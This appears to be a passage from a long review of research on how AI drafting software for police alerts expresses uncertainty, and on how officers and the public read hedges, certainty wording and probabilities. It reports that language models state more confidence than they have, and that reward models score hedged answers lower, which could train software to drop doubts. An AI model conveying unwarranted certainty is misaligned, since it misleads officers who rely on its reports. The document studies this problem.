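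Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, still have this problem. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of each step with three estimates of the model's internal confidence, based on token probabilities, repeated sampling and the model's internal activity. Average cMFG* scores for DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B ranged from 0.66 to 0.78. The scores depended more on the choice of estimate than on the choice of model, which suggests that "internal confidence" isn't one well-defined quantity.

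The team also compared ordinary models with versions given extra training on worked reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, this training lowered the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.80 to 0.46. Its internal confidence, estimated from the model's activity, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89, and its cMFG* score fell from 0.82 to 0.53. The model wrote more self-questioning phrases, but by that estimate its answers were no less stable. Prompts asking reasoning models to express their confidence faithfully made them more accurate but hardly changed how faithfully they expressed it.

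These scores cover the model's reasoning, which a dispatcher wouldn't normally see, so they don't directly measure the wording of a finished alert. But they do make it risky for software to treat "wait, maybe not" in the reasoning as a sign that a detail is doubtful. Yona and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that found reasoning models better at expressing confidence, so the question isn't settled.

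A model can express its confidence with perfect faithfulness and still get a detail wrong. Yona and colleagues call an error made with high internal confidence an "honest mistake", and faithful wording would present it as certain. Their argument covers only facts that a model recalls from training, not errors that contradict a supplied text. Dispatch software works from supplied text and audio, so the percentages in this research are only a rough guide to its performance.

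### When "very likely" means something else

Even a model that varies its hedges may not use them the way people do. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected studies in which people assigned probabilities to 115 phrases. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answer science questions using such phrases. An algorithm gave each phrase the probability that best predicted whether the answers containing it were right.

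| Phrase | Value people give it | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

The zero for "likely" is hard to take literally. The fitted values run from exactly 0 to 1, so they may be a better guide to how the phrases rank than to how often the answers were right. Several phrases also share the same value, possibly because few answers contained them. GPT-4o may have used "very likely" mainly on the questions that were hardest for it, which would make the phrase a warning sign even if most of the answers were right.

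The order of the phrases is still a problem, because the fitted values give an answer with "I think" a higher chance of being right than one with "almost certain", and a reader would assume the opposite. The fitted values usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than the human values did. On school maths problems, GPT-4o's AUROC rose from 0.41, which is worse than guessing, to about 0.60. Values fitted to one model also worked fairly well on others.

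A dispatch company could use this method to convert its model's hedges into numbers, but an officer reading "very likely" wouldn't know what number it stands for. It would be better for the software, instead of the model, to choose the phrase from a fixed list, based on a number tested against real outcomes.

### Why models sound too certain

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, looked for the cause inside Qwen3-4B using 450 short puzzles. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the clues rule out red and white, the pencil is in the blue box, but if they rule out only white, it might be in either the red or the blue one.

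In 300 of the puzzles, the clues left the answer open. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of these when it answered in ordinary words, 27% when it could answer "I don't know" and 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. The 80% may be partly due to the question, since a model could give a 5 to mean it was certain that the clues didn't settle the answer. Even so, a dispatch system with a five-point confidence field could end up with a 5 beside nearly every detail.

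The researchers then identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that they could strengthen or weaken. Weakening 20 features linked to uncertainty reduced correct expressions of doubt from 99% to zero, while weakening 20 linked to certainty changed nothing. This model therefore seems to express certainty by default, writing "might" instead of "is" only when a small group of features overrides that default strongly enough.

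Strengthening the uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 answers that expressed too much confidence in ordinary words. It changed 30 of 82 overconfident answers to "I don't know", but corrected only one of 241 overconfident ratings. The researchers had picked the features for their effect on words such as "might", so other parts of the model may control the ratings.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) also traces the problem to a small group of internal components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is right. Adjusting just ten of them greatly improved calibration. The paper suggests that training a text predictor to be an assistant may strengthen this tendency. A company running an open model could try such adjustments, but one that rents a model over the internet usually can't access its components. Mazzaccara's team also tested only one small model with its reasoning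 switched off, so larger models may work differently.

### Training models to express confidence faithfully

Liu and colleagues instead changed the training, using reinforcement learning. In this method, a model produces several responses and software adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely. The model gave a confidence number after every sentence of its responses. The software rewarded responses whose numbers matched the model's internal confidence, measured by repeated sampling. It also rewarded correct answers, so that the model couldn't improve its score by getting worse at the task.

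The new step was to have the model predict how well its numbers would match. The software scored that prediction as:

Z = 1 − (predicted match − actual match)²

The actual match is the share of sentences whose stated confidence was close to the internal confidence. If a response was more faithful than average, the software multiplied the faithfulness part of its training signal by 1 + Z, so an accurate prediction could double that part.

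The team trained the models on 2,000 general-knowledge questions and tested them on ten datasets, including maths and science. Llama 3.1 8B's average cMFG* rose from 0.60 to 0.84, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 0.54 to 0.83. With the same training but no prediction step, Llama scored 0.77 and Qwen only 0.51. Both fully trained models are small but beat Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.70, so size isn't the main obstacle. Stated confidence also matched internal confidence about equally well at low and high levels, which wouldn't happen if a model hedged everything the same way.

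Another model then turned the numbers into words, using suitable hedges supplied for each sentence, and the scores stayed at 0.82 and 0.83. Ordinary rewriting often changes how certain a claim sounds, and giving the rewriting model a specific hedge may help prevent this. It also lets a developer change the wording for different readers without retraining.

The team also calculated a Brier score comparing Llama's internal confidence with whether its answers were right (lower is better). Training reduced the score from 0.33 to 0.26, but the version without the prediction step reached 0.20. The version that best matched its words to its internal confidence therefore did not have the most accurate internal confidence. This complicates the case for using the method in dispatch, where officers depend on the details being right.

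### Checking claims against outside evidence

The methods so far get their estimates from the model itself. *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto, 2026) describes a system that also uses outside information. It rates Twitter posts about earthquakes against estimates from PAGER, a US Geological Survey service that quickly calculates shaking, the number of people exposed, and likely deaths and economic losses.

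It works in three steps, all using Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model:

1. The model sorts each post into one or more of six categories, such as affected people, damaged infrastructure or emergency response.
2. It reads the post alongside the PAGER estimates for that location. It rates the claim's plausibility from 1 to 5 and its own confidence in that rating from 0 to 100. It does this three times with different amounts of randomness, and the software averages the results.
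3. The software splits the posts into four groups, using a plausibility of 3 and a confidence of 50 as the boundaries. The model writes a separate report on each group.

The two ratings let emergency staff treat different kinds of doubt differently.

| Plausibility | Model's confidence | What staff might do |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Use the report in an early briefing |
| High | Low | Watch for more reports or send someone to check |
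| Low | High | Look for a rumour or an unusual local event |
| Low | Low | Leave it until later |

The last two groups show why the system shouldn't simply delete implausible claims. In March 2025, an earthquake in Myanmar brought down a high-rise in Bangkok, although the rest of the city had little structural damage. An early post about the collapse would have looked implausible compared with regional estimates. Douglas and colleagues use this case as an illustration but didn't run it through their system.

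The system's tests covered six earthquakes between 2014 and 2021, in Chile, Nepal, Haiti, Japan and California. The paper describes a collection of more than 200,000 posts, but the counts in its results add up to about 28,700. The plausibility ratings covered the whole scale. Confidence ranged from about 20 to 100, with a large cluster at exactly 100, so the model showed the usual overconfidence when asked for this second number.

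The team measured how varied the ratings were using entropy, which is 0 if every post gets the same rating and 2.32 if the posts are spread evenly over five levels. The entropy of the plausibility ratings was 1.82 for the 2014 earthquake in Napa, California, and between 0.89 and 1.25 for the others. It was 0 for the comparison system, which was designed to treat all posts as equally plausible. High entropy doesn't show that the ratings were accurate, since random ratings would have had even higher entropy. The four reports also differed in content to varying degrees, but the team didn't check whether the posts rated as plausible were more often true or whether the reports helped anyone make better decisions.

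The design is more promising than the evidence for it. Earthquake measurements don't depend on the person posting, so unlike repeated sampling, they can cast doubt on a post from a sincere but mistaken witness. But the model still has to compare the post with the measurements correctly, and the estimates for each earthquake stayed fixed while conditions on the ground changed.

Dispatch centres have some evidence of this kind. For example, they know which county a radio channel serves, and that would have cast doubt on the false Columbia report. Comparable evidence about the object in a man's hand outside a pharmacy is harder to find. Local crime statistics are easy to obtain, but they are almost no help in judging what this particular man is holding, and they would make a gun seem more plausible in neighbourhoods that police already consider dangerous. A security camera or a second caller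 with a better view would be far more useful.

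## How do people under time pressure read expressions of doubt?

Suppose drafting software correctly estimated a 60% chance that a man outside a pharmacy was holding a gun, and wrote "likely armed". The officer reading the alert would have to turn "likely" back into a probability, and might choose one far from 60%.

### What "likely" means to different people

Psychologists call words such as "likely" and "possible" verbal probabilities. In *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) investigated whether a curve could describe the meaning of such a word better than a single number. The curve gives each probability from 0 to 1 a membership value, which is 0 if the probability clearly doesn't fit the word, 1 if it clearly does, and in between if it partly fits. For a hypothetical officer, "likely" might have a value of 1 at 75%, 0.5 at 55% and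 0 at 20%.

Jaffe-Katz, Budescu and Wallsten (1989) noted that each person is fairly consistent in the numbers they give to a phrase, but that people differ greatly from one another. Two officers in the same car could therefore read "likely armed" differently every time without either noticing.

Some phrases are especially vague. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) cites a study in which people translated "not certain" into probabilities from 5% to 70%. Hedges written by AI are vague too. In the seven-language study by Terranova and colleagues, English speakers gave each phrase a range 23 percentage points wide on average, and some people's ranges for the same phrase didn't overlap.

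How people interpret a word like "likely" also depends on the topic. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, asked people what "likely" meant in sentences from US intelligence reports, and the average best guess was 73%. In an earlier study that used sentences about climate change, the average was 54%. Neither figure necessarily applies to an alert about a gun.

### How well standard vocabularies work

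Intelligence services have tried to solve this problem by giving the words fixed meanings. *If You Say Something Is “Likely,” How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (2018) describes how Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, asked roughly two dozen NATO officers to translate expressions of probability into numbers. Collins writes in *Words of estimative probability* that Kent recognised that the solution was to use numbers instead.

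Most organisations kept words such as "likely" and gave each one a probability range. In ICD 203, the US intelligence standard, "likely" means 55% to 80%. NATO uses 60% to 90%, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses 66% to 100%. A 62% chance is therefore "likely" under the ICD 203 and NATO standards but not under the IPCC's.

Wintle and colleagues tested whether readers understood the American ranges. They gave 924 members of the public eight sentences containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and asked them for their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the author meant. One group saw only the words. The others could open a table of official ranges, hover over the word to see its range, or read the range in brackets beside the word.

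The researchers measured how far each reader's range matched the official one:

overlap = width of the part the ranges share ÷ width from the lowest to the highest value in either range

For example, if a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15% and the standard range is 5% to 20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

| Where readers could find the official range | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
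|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a box that appeared over the word | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets beside the word | 66% | 82% |

The overlap measure is harsh, because ranges that don't touch get a negative score, but both columns show that a fixed vocabulary helped a lot only when the numbers were in front of the reader. Fewer than half the people with a link to the table opened it, and those who did opened it for an average of two of the eight sentences.

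Police officers could learn a list in training, which these participants hadn't done. But Wintle and colleagues cite research on weather forecasters, who learn fixed meanings for such words and still interpret them differently when the context changes.

Adding "(55–80%)" after "likely armed" takes only nine characters, including the space, so the numbers would easily fit in an alert, but they are harder to justify. If a woman glimpsed something black for a second, nobody has a sound basis for choosing 55% over 35%, and readers tend to assume that a number comes from a measurement or calculation. Analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit resisted adding numbers for this reason, although they later got used to them. Until a drafting system has estimates that match real outcomes, printing a range would make a guess look like an established result.

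### What a phrase draws attention to

Numbers also can't capture everything a phrase conveys. "Possibly armed" makes the reader think about a gun, while "weapon not confirmed" draws attention to the chance that there isn't one. Teigen calls this directionality. Asking people for reasons is one way to detect it. When told that a tennis player "has a chance" of winning, people point to her skill, but when told that her victory is "uncertain", they point to her opponent's.

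Whether a phrase stresses that something might happen or that it might not can change people's decisions. In an experiment by Teigen and Brun, people advised a migraine patient on whether to try a controversial new treatment. Nearly all recommended it after reading that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did after reading that this was "quite uncertain". People took both phrases to mean a probability of about 30% to 35%, so the difference came from the wording. Among people who saw only a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

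The participants had no deadline and were in no danger, so the effect on police could be larger or smaller. Still, directionality may help to explain Taylor's simulator result, because "appears to be holding a gun" expresses doubt but directs attention to the gun. "Weapon not confirmed" carries the opposite risk of making officers less careful around an armed man.

The research Teigen reviews suggests three further ways in which officers might misread a hedge:

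- **Repetition can sound like confirmation.** When two financial advisers each say a rise is "rather likely", people conclude that it is "quite likely". With "not completely certain", hearing it twice makes the rise seem less likely. An officer who reads "possibly armed" on a screen and then hears it on the radio could become more convinced, even though both messages come from the same call.
- **A change of phrase can suggest a trend.** Speakers tend to call a 60% chance "probable" if it has risen from 30%, and "not certain" if it has fallen from 90%. An update that says "weapon not confirmed" could therefore suggest that the evidence for a gun has weakened when nothing has changed.
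- **Readers may take a hedge for tact.** Doctors sometimes say a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they mean "probably", and patients often recognise the understatement. Officers who expect dispatchers to be cautious might correct "possibly armed" upwards in the same way.

### Why a plain statement sounds checked

A plain statement, such as "armed with handgun", can sound more certain than one labelled "certain". Teigen and Juanchich (2024), in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, compared the two in nine studies with 2,784 participants. Standard vocabularies usually leave out plain statements and put "certain" or "almost certain" at the top of the scale.

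In one study, people decided whether they would accept or want to check everyday statements. They leaned towards accepting plain statements 65% of the time, but only 43% of the time when the statement included a word such as "certainly" or "definitely". "Jack surely owns two cars" made people more suspicious than "Jack owns two cars", presumably because people add "surely" only when there is some doubt.

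Another study used short dialogues. In one, a woman woken by a noise at night tells her partner the time. Participants judged whether she had checked it or was guessing.

| Share who thought the speaker had checked | Plain statement | "It is certain" or similar | "I am certain" or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of night | 70% | 38% | 28% |
| Water temperature at the beach | 33% | 11% | 7% |
| Alcohol content of a drink | 54% | 58% | 21% |

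This is a sensible way to interpret people. When the researchers asked a class of students what they would say in the woman's place, 20 out of 25 chose "It is three o'clock" for when they had a watch to look at, and 19 out of 25 chose "I am certain it is three o'clock" for when they didn't.

When software writes "armed with handgun" whether or not anyone has checked, the lack of a hedge doesn't show that the detail is certain. But leaving out the caller's "I think" implies that the detail needs no qualification, so an officer used to human speakers may assume that somebody saw the gun clearly.

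People didn't always prefer plain statements. When experts predicted an election or a rise in sea level, about 70% of people trusted "it is certain" more than the plain version. This fell to 42% when the researchers changed the phrase to "I am certain". Some preferences for plain statements were also modest, such as 58% to 42% for a driving distance. The studies are good evidence that a plain statement sounds about as confident as one labelled "certain", and often more so. They didn't test "confirmed", which an officer might take to mean that somebody had checked.

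People also tend to read a plain number as exact. Participants read that a plan would save 200 of 600 people in danger. Among those who chose the plan, 9% thought it might save more than 200. When the text said it was "certain" that 200 would be saved, 39% thought it might save more. Officers may likewise read "two suspects" in an alert as exactly two, when the caller only meant that she had seen two. They might then stop looking once they have found both.

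Admitting doubt can also protect the writer's reputation. In the first study, two speakers each gave a distance of 50 miles, which was wrong by ten. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the plain estimate 2.3 for correctness, compared with 5.3 when the speaker had said he was "not certain".

### How stated doubt changes reliance on AI

People treat plain statements from AI as confident. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 25 people saw difficult questions about capital cities and the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". They chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that began with words expressing certainty. When the answer began with a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

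The researchers then had new groups of 25 play 50 rounds in which they saw the full answer and learned whether they had been right to rely on it. Players gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one and scored nothing for looking it up. When the AI hedged only its wrong answers, people made the right choice 97% of the time.

In another group, five of the first 20 answers were wrong but sounded confident. The AI's wording was accurate for the remaining 30 rounds, but people made the right choice in only 86% of them. Five unnecessary hedges on correct answers had no such lasting effect, and people in that group reached 98% in the later rounds. If officers react similarly, a few confident mistakes early on could leave them less able to use the system's hedges even after the developer fixes the problem. The groups were small, however, and looking up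 an answer took no effort, whereas an officer has to spend time checking a detail.

In *Examining the Impact of Large Language Models’ Uncertainty Expression*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the internet. Most participants also saw an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. For some of these participants, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".

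| What participants saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| Half the answers with "I'm not sure, but" or similar | 75% | 73% |
| Half the answers with "It's unclear, but" or similar | 78% | 68% |
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference. They raised accuracy to about the level people reached without AI.

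The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. People who saw the first-person hedges did almost equally well on hedged and unhedged answers, at 76% and 74%. The hedges therefore seem to have made people more cautious about the whole system, which helped because the system was wrong half the time. With more reliable software, the same caution would slow people down and prevent fewer mistakes. The first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, so a vendor may have a commercial reason to leave them out.

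A hedge is more useful if it appears on the answers most likely to be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared three models' token probabilities with people's estimates of whether the models were right. The probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, little better than guessing, so the wording left out useful information about reliability that the probabilities contained.

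Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. A fluent paragraph about a suspect could therefore seem more reliable than a short line based on the same call.

The team next calculated what would happen if each explanation began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" to match the model's confidence. People's estimates became more accurate, but their own answers didn't improve, because most didn't know enough to find better ones. A patrol officer who doubts a detail can also lack the information to correct it, unless the dispatcher still has the caller on the line.

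### What time pressure adds

None of these experiments tested how people read hedges under time pressure. Kim's participants spent about two minutes on each question, but an officer may have only a few seconds. The closest recent evidence is about AI advice without hedges.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts did this alone, then repeated it at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. They had a time limit for half the images. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

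The researchers measured how far the experts moved towards the AI:

reliance = |final estimate − own first estimate| ÷ (|final estimate − AI's estimate| + |final estimate − own first estimate|)

The experts' average reliance on the AI was significantly higher when they had a time limit. A reliance score of 0 means an expert ignored the AI, and 1 means the expert adopted its estimate. An expert who first said 20%, saw the AI's 60% and settled on 40% would score 20 ÷ (20 + 20) = 0.5.

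The AI improved the experts' estimates overall and offset some of the harm from hurrying. But in about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert moved from the correct side of a medically important threshold to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

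The 7% may be too high, because experts who judge the same image twice sometimes change their minds without any advice, and the study had no group that repeated the task without AI. Rosbach and colleagues also cite conflicting earlier research on time pressure, with one study in which people relied more on automation when they had to hurry and another in which they relied on it less.

An estimate of tumour cells can move a few points towards a wrong answer, but an officer approving a draft alert either leaves "armed" in or takes it out. The frequency of reversals is therefore more relevant to alerts than the size of shifts in an estimate. Reversals didn't become more common under time pressure, but with only 28 experts, the study could easily have missed an increase.

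### The person who approves the draft

The pathologists looked at the original image every time, which gave them an advantage over a supervisor who rereads only the finished BOLO.

An approver also has to be willing to leave a question open. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes several experiments in which people could decline to answer. In one experiment, those who couldn't consult an AI declined 36% of the time. Being able to ask an AI sharply reduced this, and in another experiment almost nobody declined. The advice also nearly doubled people's confidence. Paying them for accuracy didn't make them significantly more willing to decline.

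For the pharmacy call, the right entry in the weapon field may be "unknown". If the field already contains "handgun", the approver has to replace a definite answer with "unknown", and people in these experiments became reluctant to make that kind of change. An approver's confidence is also a poor sign that the draft is right. Rosbach's experts relied more on the AI when they felt more confident in their assisted answers, though more experienced experts relied on it less.

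Highlighting doubtful words could help, because people react to doubt about a particular answer. In Kim's experiment, participants reported using the AI's answer 73% of the time when it had no hedge and 57% of the time when it began with a phrase like "I'm not sure". But highlighting can also create a false sense of security about the words left unmarked. Researchers on automation distinguish commission errors, in which people accept a wrong output, from omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. If the software highlights "handgun" but not "at train station", the approver may check the weapon carefully but let a wrong location through, assuming it has already been checked.

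A link to the audio could help approvers, since the caller's hesitation is easy to hear, but they may not click it. None of these experiments tested audio links, but Kim's participants clicked a source link for only about a third of the AI's answers, and hedges didn't significantly increase the rate. If approvers replayed the audio for a third of the details and were no more likely to check the wrong ones, about two-thirds of the errors would go out unchecked. Professional approvers might check more often because the job requires it, or less often during a busy shift.

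Wintle's result for brackets suggests showing the evidence without requiring a click. The screen could put the caller's words, "something black in his hand anyway", directly beside "handgun", so the approver would see the mismatch while reading the draft. Alternatively, the approver could see those words first and fill in the weapon field before seeing the software's version. This second design takes longer, so a centre might use it only for weapons. Both ideas still need testing with dispatchers.

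If a vendor trains its software on approvers' choices, those choices could also affect later drafts. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined a reward model, which learns from people's preferences to score AI answers during training. The model's average score was 4.03 for plain answers, 0.82 for confident ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. In the human preference data behind such models, hedges were only slightly more common in rejected texts (5.0%) than in preferred ones (4.5%). So even if busy approvers dislike hedges only slightly, training on their choices could teach the software to leave out the doubts they are supposed to check.

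## Should a public warning sound certain?

People who write public warnings in the United States learn to avoid hedges. COMET's *Style Considerations*, a weather-service training lesson on warnings about non-weather emergencies, includes the rule "Be Certain". Under that rule, writers should keep any sense of uncertainty out of both content and tone.

*The Warning Lexicon* (Sutton, Olson and Waugh, 2023) draws the same advice from a 1990 review by the warning researchers Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen. In Mileti and Sorensen's model, an effective warning covers the hazard and its consequences, the place, the time, what to do and who is sending the message. It should also be clear, specific, consistent and certain.

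### Why certainty might protect people

Most people check a warning before they act on it. They look out of the window, phone someone or read the news. COMET's lesson calls this the confirming step and teaches that people spend longer on it when a message is vague. A hedge could have the same effect, since people in the quiz about capital cities usually chose to look up answers that began with a hedge. If a student spends three minutes checking whether there is a gunman outside, the door stays unlocked for those three minutes.

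A warning also has to overcome people's assumption that nothing is wrong, and the word "possibly" gives them a reason to carry on as normal. Jeannette Sutton, a sociologist at the University at Albany, told Congress that convincing people they are at risk is one of the hardest parts of warning them (*Effective Alerts and Warnings*, 2025).

Another argument concerns costs. Suppose p is the chance that the danger is real, L is the harm to someone who ignores it and C is the cost of taking precautions. Precautions are worth taking when:

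p × L > C, which is the same as p > C ÷ L

If meeting a gunman unprotected is 1,000 times as bad as locking a door for nothing, then a more than 0.1% chance of meeting one justifies locking the door. The writer can therefore be certain about the advice while doubting that there is any danger, so the alert can say "lock your door" without hedging.

*The Warning Lexicon* says that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) originally required an event to be "certain" for a Wireless Emergency Alert (WEA), but counted anything with at least a 50% chance of happening as certain. An alert written in the recommended style could therefore sound certain about something as likely as not. FEMA later allowed other public safety messages too, including police requests to be on the lookout.

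However, firm wording doesn't always stop people from seeking confirmation. In May 2026, nearly 52,000 residents of Austin, Texas, received an order to shelter in place because a "dangerous violent person with warrants" was nearby. KEDT's *Austin Police commit to making emergency alerts clearer after confusing, 'spammy' texts* (2026) reports that some residents thought the message was spam, partly because it didn't mention Austin. Days later, police told more than 1,300 people to "evacuate immediately", and about an hour later lifted an order to "shelter in place". Residents phoned the city's information line to find out what was happening. Both orders sounded certain, but people couldn't tell who had sent them or whether the orders applied to them.

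### Being definite about what nobody knows

COMET's lesson lets writers express some doubt, but tells them to be specific about what is unknown, describe it "in certain terms" and not guess. If the event may not happen, they should give its likelihood in simple terms. If an instruction is only a precaution, they should say so.

These rules are compatible if "certain" means definite. "Possibly armed" leaves readers to guess what is known. "Police do not know whether he has a gun" also expresses doubt, but it is definite and true. The lesson also rejects a common excuse for withholding information, that the public will panic, because research doesn't support it.

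PreventionWeb's *key elements of effective warnings*, guidance from a United Nations website on disaster risk, follows a similar pattern in its examples. Its model wildfire warning gives a firm order, "EVACUATE NOW", but describes the consequences as possible: wildfires "can cause injury or death".

Writers in a hurry may remember only the words "be certain". A developer who copied those words into a drafting model's instructions without the other rules would encourage the model to remove expressions of doubt, which models often do anyway.

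### The case for giving the odds

Weather forecasters are moving towards stating uncertainty openly. Heggli, Hatchett and colleagues report in *Visual Communication of Probabilistic Information to Enhance Decision Support* that the National Weather Service is asking its regional offices to use more probabilities. In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing for University College London's Warning Research Centre, Mackie recommends including uncertainty in every warning. She compares issuing a warning to buying fire insurance, which isn't a mistake just because the house never burns down.

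*Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (2022), a research review, concludes that ordinary people can use well-presented probabilities and generally make better decisions with them.

In *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment* (Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues, 2022), 489 students played a game involving 40 storms. Each storm moved towards the player's home over seven forecast updates, and the player could take shelter, decide not to, or wait. Players lost 303 points for sheltering at the first update, more for sheltering later, and 1,500 for being hit without shelter. Some players saw the usual "watch" and "warning" labels, while others saw colours, percentages, ranges of percentages, or colours with ranges.

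| What players saw | Average overestimate when the true chance was 25–40% | Share of storms for which they sheltered | Average points lost compared with the best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch or warning | 34 percentage points | 37% | 6.7 |
| Colours alone | 42 percentage points | 36% | 5.8 |
| A percentage | 18 percentage points | 26% | 4.1 |

Players who saw percentages judged the risk most accurately and made the best decisions, but they also took shelter least often. They did better than the other groups because the game's penalty for a direct hit was only three to five times its penalty for sheltering. A real tornado can kill someone who doesn't take shelter, so an official might reasonably prefer the extra caution of the other groups. The players were students, mostly from Washington State, where tornadoes are rare.

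Ranges such as "13%–24%" worked nearly as well as single percentages, so forecasters don't need to pretend to have an exact figure. Players who saw only colours tended to expect worse damage when a hit was more likely, even though the researchers had told everyone that all the storms were equally strong and that the colours showed only the chance of a hit. The correlation between these players' ratings of likelihood and severity was 0.79, compared with 0.58 for players who saw percentages. If an alert used colour to show confidence in a suspect's description, readers could similarly take red to mean that he was more dangerous.

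In *The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings*, Fields (2025) tested 347 people from the American Midwest and South, nearly all of whom had experienced a tornado or a tornado warning. About half the participants saw the usual solid red warning area, and the rest saw an area coloured by probability. Each person viewed three maps, which placed them near the start, middle and far end of the tornado's expected path.

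Participants rated a hit near the start as more likely with the probability map than with the solid red area, at 6.5 against 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated a hit at the far end as less likely, at 3.5 against 4.7. On average, they were less inclined to act at once with the probability map, scoring 3.8 out of 5 compared with 4.1. The probability map concentrated concern where the risk was highest, as its designers intended, but an agency that wants everyone in the area to take cover would prefer the solid red. All the participants saw the maps in the same order, so some of the change could have come from seeing a third warning in a row.

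### What the tests of complete messages measured

Sutton's research focuses on a more basic failure, which is that most alerts leave out essential information. She told Congress that only 8.5% of the WEAs sent between 2012 and 2022 contained all five of source, hazard, location, time and guidance. Many agencies still send only the short, 90-character version. To use the system, an agency needs only one person to finish a two-hour online course and one to show that they can send a test message, which may be just the word "test" three times.

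*The Warning Lexicon* provides standard wording for 48 hazards, with 112 statements telling people what to do. Sutton, Olson and Waugh developed it by analyzing 470 message templates from eight American metropolitan areas, then asking experts to check the facts and the language. A writer picks the statements that fit the hazard and fills in details such as the location and time.

*The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) compared messages built this way with incomplete and complete examples of current practice for five hazards, including law enforcement incidents. People who read the standardised messages understood and believed them more, and felt better able to follow the advice.

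Belief is a useful measure if the message is true, but wording that makes people believe an accurate flood warning might also make them believe a wrong description of a suspect. The experiment tested whole message styles, so it can't show how much "certain" wording contributed. *The Warning Lexicon* acknowledges that this field mostly measures what people think of a message instead of what they do. People reading an imaginary alert also can't see whether their neighbours are leaving, which might affect their decision in a real emergency.

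Sutton also has a professional stake in the approach, because she helped design software for writing complete messages and runs a training and consulting business. That doesn't make the experiments wrong, but tests by other teams would be valuable.

AMBER Alerts, which ask the public to look for abducted children, are closer to police lookout notices. *The Warning Lexicon* leaves out missing-person messages because they don't ask readers to protect themselves, so Cain, Sutton and colleagues (2026) tested a separate framework in *Improving AMBER Alerts*. They randomly assigned people to see either an incomplete message with a link, which resembled normal practice, or a complete plain-language message with or without a link.

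Few people in any group clicked the link. Among those who didn't, the complete messages led to better understanding, belief and recall, and gave people more confidence that they could act. The message itself should therefore include the important details, including any doubt about a vehicle description, because most readers won't see a caveat on a linked page. The trial didn't compare firm descriptions with doubtful ones, so how the caveat would affect readers is unknown from this evidence.

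### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Some writers worry about a "cry wolf" effect, in which each false alarm makes the public less likely to respond to the next warning. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) tested this with a game about icy roads. On each of 60 nights, students chose whether to pay $1,000 of pretend money to salt a town's roads or to pay nothing and risk a $5,000 penalty if it froze. By the formula above, salting was worth the money when the chance of freezing was over 20%.

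Most of the 354 students whose results LeClerc analysed also saw a computer's advice on whether to salt. He varied how high the chance of freezing had to be before the computer recommended salting. A lower threshold produced more false alarms. LeClerc scored compliance against the decisions of students who received no advice, so a score of 1 means the advice made no difference.

| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salting | False alarms as a share of its warnings | Compliance with advice alone | Compliance when students also saw the chance of freezing |
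|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 64% | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 60% | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 53% | 0.99 | 1.00 |

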